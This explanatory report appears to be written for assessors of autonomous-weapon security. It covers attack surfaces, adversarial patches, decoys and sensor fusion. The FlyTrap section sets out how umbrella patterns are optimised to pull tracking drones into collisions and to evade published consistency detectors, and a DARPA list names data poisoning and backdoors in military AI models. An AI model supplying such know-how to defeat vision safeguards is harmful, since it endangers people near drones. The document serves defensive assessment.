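# Cyber-Physical Security of Autonomous Weapons: Sensors, Data Links, Software and Updates

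## What an autonomous weapon is made of and how it can be attacked

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It relies on its sensors, radio links and software to do this, and an enemy who tampers with any of them may change where the weapon goes or what it hits. Cyber-physical security is the field that protects machines with computer-controlled physical parts from such tampering. Most modern weapons are machines of this kind. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), points out that an attack on one of them, unlike most attacks on office computers, can kill people.

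### Definitions and degrees of human control

The definition above follows US policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, takes it from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Governments have not agreed on a common definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, is similar to the US wording. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but governments have agreed to the text only provisionally. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June 2026, so the wording may have changed.

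Other definitions are stricter. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) cites a British one that requires the machine to understand "higher-level" intent and choose its own course of action. Few weapons in service would meet it. The American definition is more useful to a security assessor because it depends on whether a person stands between a false input and a strike, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

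That person can have one of three roles. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. A "fire and forget" missile is in this category, since a person picked its target before launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself but someone can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch or stop the weapon. A weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous, because it will strike if that person does nothing.

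These labels describe a mode of operation more than a type of weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move between modes, and note that an operator's power to cancel can change during a mission. An assessor should therefore judge the weapon in the least supervised mode it can enter, even if the manufacturer advertises closer supervision.

Analysts also disagree about which parts of a system count as the weapon. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the new definition should cover the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, because the choice of what to strike is increasingly made there. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues only for tightening the existing categories,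 which it says people routinely confuse. The definition matters less for security than for law. Software that sends a drone its targets is one of the drone's inputs, so the assessor has to examine it under either definition.

### One mission of the example drone

The example drone is an invented loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who built a dataset of 381 military systems, found in 2017 that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets on their own. Humans set the loitering time, the area and the category of target beforehand. Today, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself. (The same paper elsewhere describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems",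 so the boundary is evidently not sharp even for specialists.)

The example drone carries a camera and a thermal sensor, which registers heat. A satellite receiver calculates the drone's position from navigation signals. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, which lets the computer estimate position for a while without satellites. The drone also has a radio and an onboard computer. The computer runs flight code, which programmers wrote line by line, and a target recogniser, a learned model whose rules come from training on many labelled images. Perception means the sensors together with the software that turns their signals into a picture of objects and positions. The crew uses a ground station to plan missions and load updates.

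*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides drone operations into seven phases, beginning with mission planning. In that phase, staff at the example drone's ground station enter a search area, a time limit and a permitted type of target, such as radar trucks. The crew then calibrates the sensors, confirms that the right software and mission file are aboard, and sets up the radio link. After launch, the drone navigates to the search area using satellite and inertial data and begins to circle.

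The recogniser receives images several times a second and returns a label with a score, such as "radar truck, 0.93". The flight code then checks that the score is above the threshold, the position is inside the permitted area, time remains, and the operator has not sent an order to abort. If every condition holds, the drone dives. If it loses contact with the operator first, it follows the lost-link behaviour its makers programmed. It might fly home, ditch in an empty field, or carry on and strike, even though the person who was on the loop at launch can no longer intervene.

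Boulanin and Verbruggen describe all autonomy in physical systems as a chain of sensing, deciding and acting. Each step uses the result of the one before. The flight code processes a false position the same way as a true one unless the designers added a comparison with a second source. The same holds for a false label.

When a munition strikes its target, two of the seven phases, the return and the post-flight inspection, never happen. This is a security problem because operators can't check the software and sensors afterwards, as they can when a reusable drone lands. The example drone destroys most traces of tampering along with itself, so the only records left are those it has already sent back.

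### Why one change can alter a whole fleet

A weapon is software-defined when its behaviour depends mainly on the code and data loaded into it, so its owner can change what it does without changing the hardware. Autonomous weapons are an extreme case. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called autonomy primarily a "software endeavour" in 2012. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree that although sensors and motors matter, the sensing and decision software determines how much a machine can do alone.

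If the maker of the example drone lowers the recogniser's threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, only a few characters in a file change. Once ground crews have loaded that file into 500 drones, all 500 will attack objects they would have ignored the day before. Unlike a cracked propeller, which brings down one drone, a bad update, whether accidental or malicious, produces a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units or safeguards fail together. The software that assigns targets to a whole force carries the same risk, since one piece of false data there can reach every drone it directs.

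The ease of change also helps the defender, who can in principle repair a fleet as fast as an enemy could corrupt it, but in practice repairs are slow. Officials of one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can take new software only at particular locations. Meanwhile, the developers of commercial components usually announce their patches in public, so attackers can learn where unpatched systems are weak. An owner who rushes to fix these flaws may field code that has not been properly tested. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, a change to an autonomous weapon's operating state requires the weapon to be tested and evaluated again.

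### Stealing, blocking and falsifying

Security engineers sort attacks by whether the defender loses confidentiality, availability or integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information or get into a system. Availability means that authorised users can get information and services when they need them. Integrity means that data or code is what it should be and that nobody has altered or faked it.

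Shrestha and colleagues describe a loss of confidentiality in 2011, when malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones. The malware had spread on removable drives, across the gap meant to separate classified networks from public ones. Jamming attacks availability by covering a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. In a spoofing attack, which targets integrity, the enemy sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

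GAO's definition of integrity is narrower, covering information that unauthorised users modify or delete. This works for files but fits poorly with a weapon that relies on sensors, because an enemy can paint a misleading pattern on a truck without modifying any information in the system. The camera records the pattern accurately. An assessor using the narrow definition could pass a weapon because its files are intact, even though it misidentifies what is on the battlefield.

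Integrity matters most when a machine decides, because safeguards work only if something triggers them. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off an engagement or ask the operator if it cannot complete the engagement as its commander intended. The flight code can treat a missing position from a jammed receiver as a reason to stop, but a spoofed receiver delivers a position that looks normal, so the drone flies on. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone might notice that the river on the screen is on the wrong side of the village, but the example drone can fly with nobody watching.

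This ranking has exceptions. Most weapons that could engage targets autonomously in 2017 were defensive systems for cases where people cannot react in time, and a ship's crew may die if its missile defence stops working. Confidentiality also matters more than it first seems, because attackers who know more about a system have more ways to attack it. For example, an enemy who has read the flight code knows what false data the software will accept.

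### What testers found, and what managers believed

The Pentagon already knew of these dangers. Its 2012 directive listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. But officials told GAO that until around 2014 cybersecurity carried little weight in weapons acquisition, and that programme offices tried to avoid security assessments on the ground that nobody had set them any security requirements.

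GAO's 2018 audit is the best public record of the result. GAO read assessment reports on weapons the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed nine programme offices. Testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing. A team of two needed an hour to get into one weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official objected that such timings mean little because a determined enemy can spend months, but GAO kept the example to show how easy it was. In one system, managers had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and testers got in again through those left unfixed.

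Many managers nonetheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been assessed. When asked for evidence, officials at one agency listed the security controls they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy would lack. The testers' case is stronger, because this information made up for some of the time that a capable enemy would have. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had 41 hours. The teams also mostly used basic to moderate techniques and generally did not test special components such as industrial control systems.

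GAO's findings may not fully apply to the example drone, because GAO looked at very large programmes, its nine offices were not a representative sample, and makers may have fixed the flaws before fielding. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, the security researcher Olejnik also cites a report from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, which argues that weapons offer attackers few points of access and use unusual technology. That argument fits a missile in a sealed canister better than a drone that must observe enemy territory and receive radio signals to work. GAO also notes that many weapons run on commercial and open-source software, and Olejnik accepts that an enemy might insert something through a supplier.

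Weapon cybersecurity has improved slowly since then. GAO's follow-up audit, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found more testing during development, but three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements. In May 2026, Navy officials still did not expect to finish guidance on such requirements until the end of fiscal year 2028.

### The assessor's first task: a table of inputs

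A weapon's attack surface is every point where an adversary can feed something into it or change it. Test officials told GAO that programmes had generally not understood the many ways information flows in and out of their systems. Several managers were reassured by the lack of a direct internet connection and overlooked radio and radar receivers. So the assessor starts by listing every input and asks who can reach it, what the weapon does with it, and who or what would notice if it were false.

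The Pentagon's testers sort attackers into three groups by their access. Insiders have both a login and physical access. "Near-siders", such as a visitor on a ship tour, can touch the system but have no right to use it. Remote users have neither a login nor physical access. A fourth group can attack an autonomous weapon without ever connecting to it, by putting something where its sensors will detect it.

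Assessors are most likely to answer the last question too generously. GAO describes a test team that worked for several weeks without detection, and another that went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another case, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but people had stopped looking at it because it was always red. Keeping logs is therefore not a sufficient answer unless someone reads them.

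Filled in for the example drone, the table looks like this.

| Input | Who can reach it | What the drone does with it | Who or what would notice a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene before the camera and thermal sensor | Anyone who can place, paint, cover or heat an object in the search area | The recogniser labels objects as targets or non-targets | An operator watching the video; a comparison of the two sensors, if the code makes one |
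| Satellite navigation signals | Anyone with a suitable transmitter in range | Calculates its position, and so whether it may attack | A comparison with the inertial unit |
| Inertial readings | Mainly those who make, fit or service the unit | Keeps stable and estimates position between satellite fixes | Calibration before launch; a comparison with satellite data |
| Data on the wiring between parts | Anyone who supplied or handled a connected part | Treats it as genuine readings or commands | Authentication between parts, if the designers included it |
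| Radio messages | The operator; an enemy transmitter; an intruder in the ground network | Obeys commands, including the order to abort | Authentication of messages; an operator who sees the drone disobey |
| The mission file | Ground-station staff; an intruder in the station | Takes from it the area, time limit and target types | A second person who compares the loaded file with the order |
| Updates to flight code and firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device's hardware) | The maker; ground crew; a thief of the signing key, the secret with which the maker marks genuine software | Replaces the instructions behind every other row | A signature check on board, though not if the key is stolen; tests before release |
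| The recogniser file | Developers; anyone who can get into their systems | Uses it for every identification | Tests on images that the developers did not choose |
| Training images and labels | Data collectors, labellers, database staff; people in the places where collectors film | Nothing directly: developers train the recogniser on them | Reviewers who trace where each batch came from |
| Bought-in parts and code | The supply chain: everyone who contributes parts, code, data or tools | Runs them as its own | Inspection and acceptance tests |
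| Service ports and removable drives | Anyone who handles the drone or the station | Copies files in and out | Port records, if someone reads them |
| Trial images that an enemy shows to a captured drone or copied recogniser | Whoever holds the drone or the copy | Returns labels and scores, from which the enemy learns what fools it | Probably nobody on the owner's side |

### Checking the table against DARPA's eight entry points

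A home-made list needs checking against someone else's. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, provides one. SABER is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a red team for military AI, that is, a group of testers who attack a system as an enemy would, with its owner's permission. One diagram follows an AI battlefield system from data collection to use and marks eight places where an attacker can enter. In plain words, the attacker can:

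1. arrange the surroundings so that the developers collect misleading training data;
2. tamper with the sensors themselves;
3. corrupt the data on its way from the sensors to storage;
4. break into the database and alter the data there;
5. alter the model directly;
6. degrade the stream of data that the finished model receives in use;
7. probe the model to extract its workings or reconstruct its training data;
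8. set off a backdoor, or show the model an adversarial patch, so that it fails in the field.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in code or a model that a chosen trigger sets off. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. An adversarial patch is an adversarial example that an attacker can print or paint and leave in the scene.

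All eight belong in the table, but a table that covered only the flight would omit several. Arranged surroundings, corrupted storage and an altered model compromise the weapon during development, perhaps years before anyone launches a drone, and every file may carry a valid signature by launch day. The feeds between sensor and computer should have their own row, though they are easy to forget because they seem to be internal to the machine. In one weapon that GAO describes, internal messages travelled unencrypted, and an ordinary user could read an administrator's password from them. Probing is the hardest to fit in because the enemy is taking information out of the weapon. It is included because what the enemy learns from one captured drone may work against every other drone with the same recogniser.

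None of the diagram's eight points deals specifically with the operator's commands, the mission file or updates to the flight code. The omission is deliberate, because Bastian's programme leaves out conventional cyber and electronic attacks that do not act on the AI. But an assessor who used the diagram as a complete checklist would miss some of the most direct ways to redirect the drone.

The diagram also doesn't show how likely each attack is. According to Bastian's slides, the operational risks are unknown, and as of March 2025 nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings. GAO treats risk as a product of the enemy's intent and ability, the weakness itself and the consequences, and the table covers only part of that. The table gives the assessor a list of places to test, and the most people can reach the scene in front of the camera.

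## Checking whether cameras and other sensors can be deceived

The scene in front of the camera comes first in the table because an enemy can change it without touching the weapon or accessing its network. Paint alone may be enough, depending on how the recogniser turns an image into a label, how far away the camera is, and what the flight code does with that label.

### From an image to labelled boxes

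The recogniser is a neural network, a model that takes the brightness and colour of each pixel in an image as numbers and passes them through many layers of simple calculations. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), such systems learn to associate shape, texture, markings and colour with a type of target. Russian vehicles often share a camouflage scheme, so the model learns to associate that scheme with them, and nothing in the training forces it to rely on the wheels and cab instead of the paint.

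A classifier gives the whole image one label. The example drone needs a detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height, a label and a score. The software drops boxes with low scores and merges those that overlap, which might leave one box marked "radar truck, 0.93". The score shows how well the image fits what the model learned. It can be read as the probability that the label is right only if the developers have checked scores against real outcomes and adjusted them. A tracker follows an object that someone has marked in one frame. It searches each later frame for the best match and draws a box around it.

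### Adversarial examples on a screen and outdoors

Let M be the model, x an image and y its correct label. An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ for which

M(x) = y, but M(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ kept within a limit.

Without a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, replacing a picture of a truck with a picture of a cow would count as a successful attack. The limit can apply to the size of the change, so that no pixel changes by more than a small amount and a person notices nothing. It can also apply to location, so that the attacker can change only one patch of the image, but can change it freely. With an object detector, the wrong output may be a wrong label, a missing bounding box or a box of the wrong size.

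An enemy cannot adjust every pixel that a distant camera records. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore concentrates on things an enemy can print, paint or place. A famous example is a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a vision model label it a rifle.

A printed pattern has to work from many positions. Its designer therefore looks for the δ that causes the most errors on average over many random changes of distance, angle and light. Distance is the hardest of these to overcome. A simple camera shows an object of length S at distance d as

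p = f × S / d

pixels, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If f is 1,000, a patch one metre wide covers 50 pixels at 20 metres and only 10 at 100 metres, too few to show fine detail. Tilting the patch narrows it further. Light changes it too: *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a training method for aerial detectors, points out that a patch pasted into an image behaves like a light source, whereas a printed one only reflects the light around it. Printers also can't reproduce every colour that a computer picks, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measures the range of real inks for this reason.

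### Missed targets, false targets and wrong distances

If a drone's recogniser misses a target, the mission usually fails. If developers also trained the recogniser to identify things the drone must spare, a miss can kill people, because the drone may attack an ambulance it fails to recognise.

A false target is an object that the recogniser wrongly labels as permitted. The other conditions in the flight code do not detect this error, because none of them concerns the object itself.

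If one image is enough to start an attack, causing a false target is easier than hiding a real one. Suppose the example drone checks five images a second for 20 minutes, or 6,000 in total. If it mislabels a harmless object in one image out of 1,000, it will produce six false labels on average, and as described so far it needs only one to attack. A truck, by contrast, stays hidden only if the recogniser misses it in nearly every image. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds in video of 30 frames a second. At the example drone's five frames a second, that would be one every 20 seconds. Both calculations assume that errors in successive images are independent, which is doubtful because successive images look alike. Real errors will tend to come in bursts with long gaps between them.

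In the remaining type of failure, the label is right but the distance or motion is wrong. The drone identifies the correct truck but flies to the wrong place, or treats the truck as stationary when it is moving. Tests that score only labels will not detect these errors.

### Thermal, radar and lidar

Paint that confuses a camera may do nothing to a thermal sensor, because a running engine is still warm. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect of the stripes depends on how a drone combines its camera with thermal imaging, and on whether the paint itself reduces heat or comes with thermal camouflage. Conversely, a heat source can be placed inside a dummy to make it look real to a thermal sensor.

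Radar responds to shape and material. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector on SAR images with simulated corner reflectors, small metal shapes that send a strong echo straight back. Placing reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it locates and labels objects, from 57 to 32, while scattering them at random made no difference. A transmitter that returns false echoes could in principle put noise or false information anywhere in the scene and fool human analysts too, but its operator would have to track the radar very accurately.

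Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can create false distances with well-timed light. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of security research on humanoid robots, describe how such attacks progressed from simple laser interference to manipulations that can produce arbitrary depths. Countermeasures include comparing lidar readings with those of other sensors. Lidars on robots and cars work at close range, so results for them may not apply to a fast, distant aircraft.

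### FlyTrap: an umbrella that pulls a drone closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Irvine, accepted for the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes the best-documented attack on distance estimation. The attack targets drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone flies so that the box its tracker draws around the person stays in the centre of the image and at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the flight code sends the drone forward, as if the person were moving away. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone, and the tracker shrinks its box to a small area of the pattern.

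The formula for image size shows where the drone stops. At the intended distance d₀, the person appears f × S / d₀ pixels tall, and the controller moves the drone until the reported height has that value again. If the tracker reports s times the true height, the drone comes to rest where

s × f × S / d = f × S / d₀, so d = s × d₀.

With d₀ = 20 metres and s = 0.5, the drone stops at 10 metres. Here s is a ratio of lengths, so a box with half the area has s = √0.5, about 0.71, and the drone would stop at 14 metres. Xie and colleagues define their "shrink rate" by area in one passage but use it as a ratio of lengths in their proof, so anyone comparing a manufacturer's results with theirs should ask which one the manufacturer measured. Their proof also allows for an umbrella smaller than the person. If the umbrella is 0.6 times as long as the person and the box covers half the umbrella's length,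 the drone stops at 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 metres.

A pattern with a constant s therefore pulls the drone only to a fixed point. To bring it from 12 metres to half a metre, the reported height must fall to about 4% of the true height. The researchers solved this by simulating the approach and optimising the pattern for the whole sequence of distances, a method they call progressive distance-pulling. As the drone gets closer, its camera resolves finer detail, the box shrinks again, and the drone keeps advancing.

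They tested the umbrellas against four trackers whose inner workings they knew completely (a white-box attack), then against three commercial drones without that knowledge (a black-box attack). The distances in the table correspond to the range of a net gun, the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras, and a collision.

| Target | Starting distance | Pulled within 9 m | Pulled within 6 m | Pulled within 0.5 m |
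|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four known trackers, ordinary patterns | 6–12 m | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| Two known trackers, progressive patterns | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

The 100% results are less dramatic than they look. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone along the ground in the white-box trials, rather than flying it, until the box had regained its original size. The person and place were the same as in the training videos. A drone that starts at 6 metres is already within the 9-metre limit, so the collision column is more useful to an assessor than the others.

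The tests on commercial drones used real flights, ten per drone. Only one umbrella pattern worked on them, and it lacked the progressive design. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the person was probably not enough by itself. Ten flights are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the Mini 4 Pro's zero collisions do not rule out a rate of one in four. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided collisions because its software checks the tracker's state, which the two lighter models may not do.

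Xie and colleagues designed the attack for short-range tracking, within about 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones that follow people. Some patterns still had an effect on video taken from 30 or 40 metres. The attack tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30 degrees. Its average success score fell from 54% to 34% in videos of people and places that had not been used to design the pattern. That score averages over strict and lenient definitions of success, so 34% does not mean that the attack failed two times out of three.

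The example drone is supposed to hit what it tracks, so the enemy gains little by pulling it closer at the end. An armed drone that follows a vehicle while awaiting approval is more vulnerable to this attack. For either type, the assessor should find out whether the flight code calculates distance from the size of a bounding box, and what other measurements it can check that distance against.

### Paint, dummies and decoys in current wars

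Soldiers were deceiving sensors long before researchers began computing patterns to do it. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes how Russian crews have, since late May 2026, painted white stripes or swirls over the dark green of Ural and KAMAZ trucks, including the wheels. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), explains that a model may not recognise a striped truck because such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data.

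Under the definition above, the stripes hardly count as an adversarial example, because the change is large, covers the whole vehicle and requires no calculation or knowledge of the model. This makes the method easy but imprecise, since the painters can't choose what the model will output instead. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes the paint only as potentially effective and cites experts who expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. These are predictions from people who understand the technology, rather than measurements of how many trucks survived.

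Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* shows a dummy launcher left in plain view, a tactic in which the real equipment is kept nearby under much better cover. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports mannequins in trenches. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, reports that Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones along with armed ones since 2024. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which strengthens its radar echo until it resembles that of an armed Shahed. According to media reports, decoys make up half of the swarms.

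The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 interceptor at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker spent on it. Ukraine responded by building cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. Decoys can also waste an attacker's loitering munitions, which can each strike only once. If half the radar trucks in their search area are dummies that they can't tell from real ones, half of the munitions that strike are wasted.

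Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success, but he is careful about the evidence. He saw soldiers react to a fake radio call within two minutes. He presents the effect of deception on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observation. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake.

For an assessor, the main difference between decoys and computed patterns is whether they can also fool a human operator. An operator who sees a truck with a computed pattern on its roof still sees a truck. A good decoy can fool both the operator and the recogniser, so human approval adds little protection against it.

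### How far laboratory attacks carry in the field

Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep and along its route in the desert, then filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detectors. On a screen, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, and that cheaper, ordinary methods often worked better.

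The study dates from 2022 and left out decoys and false targets, which are the greater danger when a weapon fires without approval. Its scenario was surveillance from a distance, whereas a loitering munition flies towards its target and must come within 100 feet of it. But a drone diving at 50 metres a second covers that distance, about 30 metres, in 0.6 seconds. By then the flight code has already selected the target, so a patch on the roof could disturb the drone's aim but not change which target it attacks. The patch has far more time to work on a small drone that hovers low before it attacks.

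Physical attacks have been more successful at close range in later experiments. In *ARMOR*, one printed patch was nearly as effective as its digital version. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also tested printed versions of digital patches, and still describes physical attacks on aerial detectors as relatively underexplored. The FlyTrap result is also consistent with RAND's, since 20 metres is well inside 100 feet. Success depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and a better lens raises that number. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a 65-times zoom that can read licence plates from about 250 metres. An assessor should therefore recalculate the RAND study's 100-foot limit for the weapon's own camera.

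It is less clear how much the attacker needs to know about the model. In a test on tiny images, where the attacker could alter every pixel, Zhang and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% with full knowledge of the model and to 18% with none, so secrecy made little difference. Xie and colleagues found that it made a large difference when they digitally inserted their umbrella patterns into recorded videos. A progressive pattern made for one tracker scored only 4% on average against another, and an ordinary pattern scored 13%. An attacker who can change only the surface of an umbrella, and must control the size of the tracker's box, seems to gain more from a copy of the model, which a crashed drone may supply.

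An enemy may have easier options than computing a pattern to fool the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that anyone who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the software around the model. Even the striped trucks of 2026 are closer to ordinary camouflage than to FlyTrap. Because enemies already use decoys and unfamiliar paint, an assessor with limited time should test those before computed patterns.

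### Training on more varied images

Developers can add the enemy's tricks to the training data. Retraining raised the detector's score against the radar reflectors from 32 to 56, one point below its score without reflectors. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys expects retraining to work against the stripes too, so that any specific paint job would be effective only briefly, but he says the classifier would first need thousands of images of painted vehicles.

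Someone has to notice the deception before anyone can collect those images. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing it takes hours and training personnel takes weeks, but they cannot estimate how long detection takes, which depends on luck and on how often people check. When a weapon fails to recognize a truck, it leaves no record of the mistake. The changed weapon must then go through testing again, while a crew can paint a new pattern in an afternoon. Collecting images from a battlefield also gives the enemy a chance to poison the training data.

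Broader training can also fail when no one is attacking. One detector in the Jeep experiment often labelled the vehicle a building, even with no patch present. It had been trained on satellite pictures of towns, and the Jeep was in a desert. *ARMOR* is meant to make a detector rely on the object itself instead of its surroundings, but it had trouble with blurred moving cars after training on sharp ones. The moving cars were palm-sized toys, because driving real ones fast in a small area was too dangerous. Even fewer defences are available for trackers. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for them, and of no method that mathematically guarantees a tracker's correct output within set limits.

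### Combining different sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several types of sensor. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each miss 10% of real targets and each produce a false target in 1% of cases, independently. If both must detect a target before the drone attacks, false targets fall to 0.01% but missed targets rise to 19%. If one detection is enough, missed targets fall to 1% but false targets rise to about 2%. Requiring agreement is the safer rule for a weapon that acts alone, despite the additional missed targets.

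The calculation fails when one cause affects both sensors. A full-size dummy with a heater has the right shape for the camera and warmth for the thermal sensor, so the false target rate for that object may be close to 100% under either rule. Xie and colleagues cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues on objects that neither the camera nor the lidar of a self-driving car detects. Surve and colleagues write that researchers usually test these defences against one attack at a time rather than a coordinated attack on several sensors.

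Poor software can waste the data from good sensors. In March 2018, an Uber test car with lidar, radar and cameras killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues use the official investigation as a case study. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and whenever it classified her as "other" it assumed she was standing still. It never predicted that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensor systems would not have saved her, because two of the three failed to identify her correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software keep track of each object even when its label changes, and Uber later made a change of this kind.

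### Checking consistency over time

Software can compare a truck's boxes in successive images and raise an alarm when they change in ways a real truck wouldn't, such as vanishing for one frame or jumping 10 metres sideways. At a minimum, the example drone should require the same label in the same place over many images, which removes the danger of a single false label among 6,000.

An attacker who knows about the check can design a pattern to pass it. Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap against three published defences. PercepGuard examines the shape and movement of the box. It raised an alarm in 61% of cases against the basic attack, but in only 3% after the researchers optimised the pattern to produce boxes with human proportions. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate detector and with an estimate of the person's posture. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%, which is lower than the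 66% rate for an ordinary umbrella. VisionGuard looks for abrupt movements of the vehicle and missed the attack at every setting because the drone approached smoothly.

These results show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they come from recorded videos and a simulator. The umbrella that worked on commercial drones was not optimised to evade the defences. No attack in the study combined evasion, collision and an unknown drone, so a consistency check still makes the attacker's task harder.

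A better check would use a measurement that the pattern cannot influence. FlyTrap changes the size of the box but barely changes its direction. Over flat ground, a drone at height h whose camera points at an angle θ below the horizontal is h / sin θ from its target. At 10 metres and 30 degrees, that is 20 metres. If the drone descends to 5 metres at the same angle, the distance is 10 metres, however small the box has become. Over uneven ground, a rangefinder could measure the distance instead. The flight code could then stop the drone from going closer than a set minimum. This check depends on an accurate height, so the assessor has to trace the source of the height reading, particularly if it comes from satellite signals.

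### Refusing to act when uncertain

The last defence is to do nothing when the evidence is weak. The example drone already does this in a simple way by ignoring detections that score below a threshold. Attackers plan for such thresholds. Xie and colleagues optimised their patterns for a high score as well as a small box because they knew that flight code ignores low-confidence results. The threshold works better against accidental errors than against deliberate deception, and even accidental errors can score high if the object is unlike anything in the training data.

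Disagreement between sensors, successive images or two estimates of distance is a better reason to stop than a low score from one model. Zhang and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a human. This requires a working data link, so the weapon should break off the attack by default if it receives no answer.

If the drone holds fire whenever something looks odd, the enemy can protect every truck by making it look odd. Strict checks have also often reacted to harmless things, such as ordinary umbrellas. A commander who loses too many missions this way will want a less strict check. The assessor should ask for the rates of false strikes and withheld strikes at each proposed setting, measured with decoys and unfamiliar objects as well as clean targets, and should treat any later change to that setting as a change to the weapon.

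## Checking whether the weapon knows where it is

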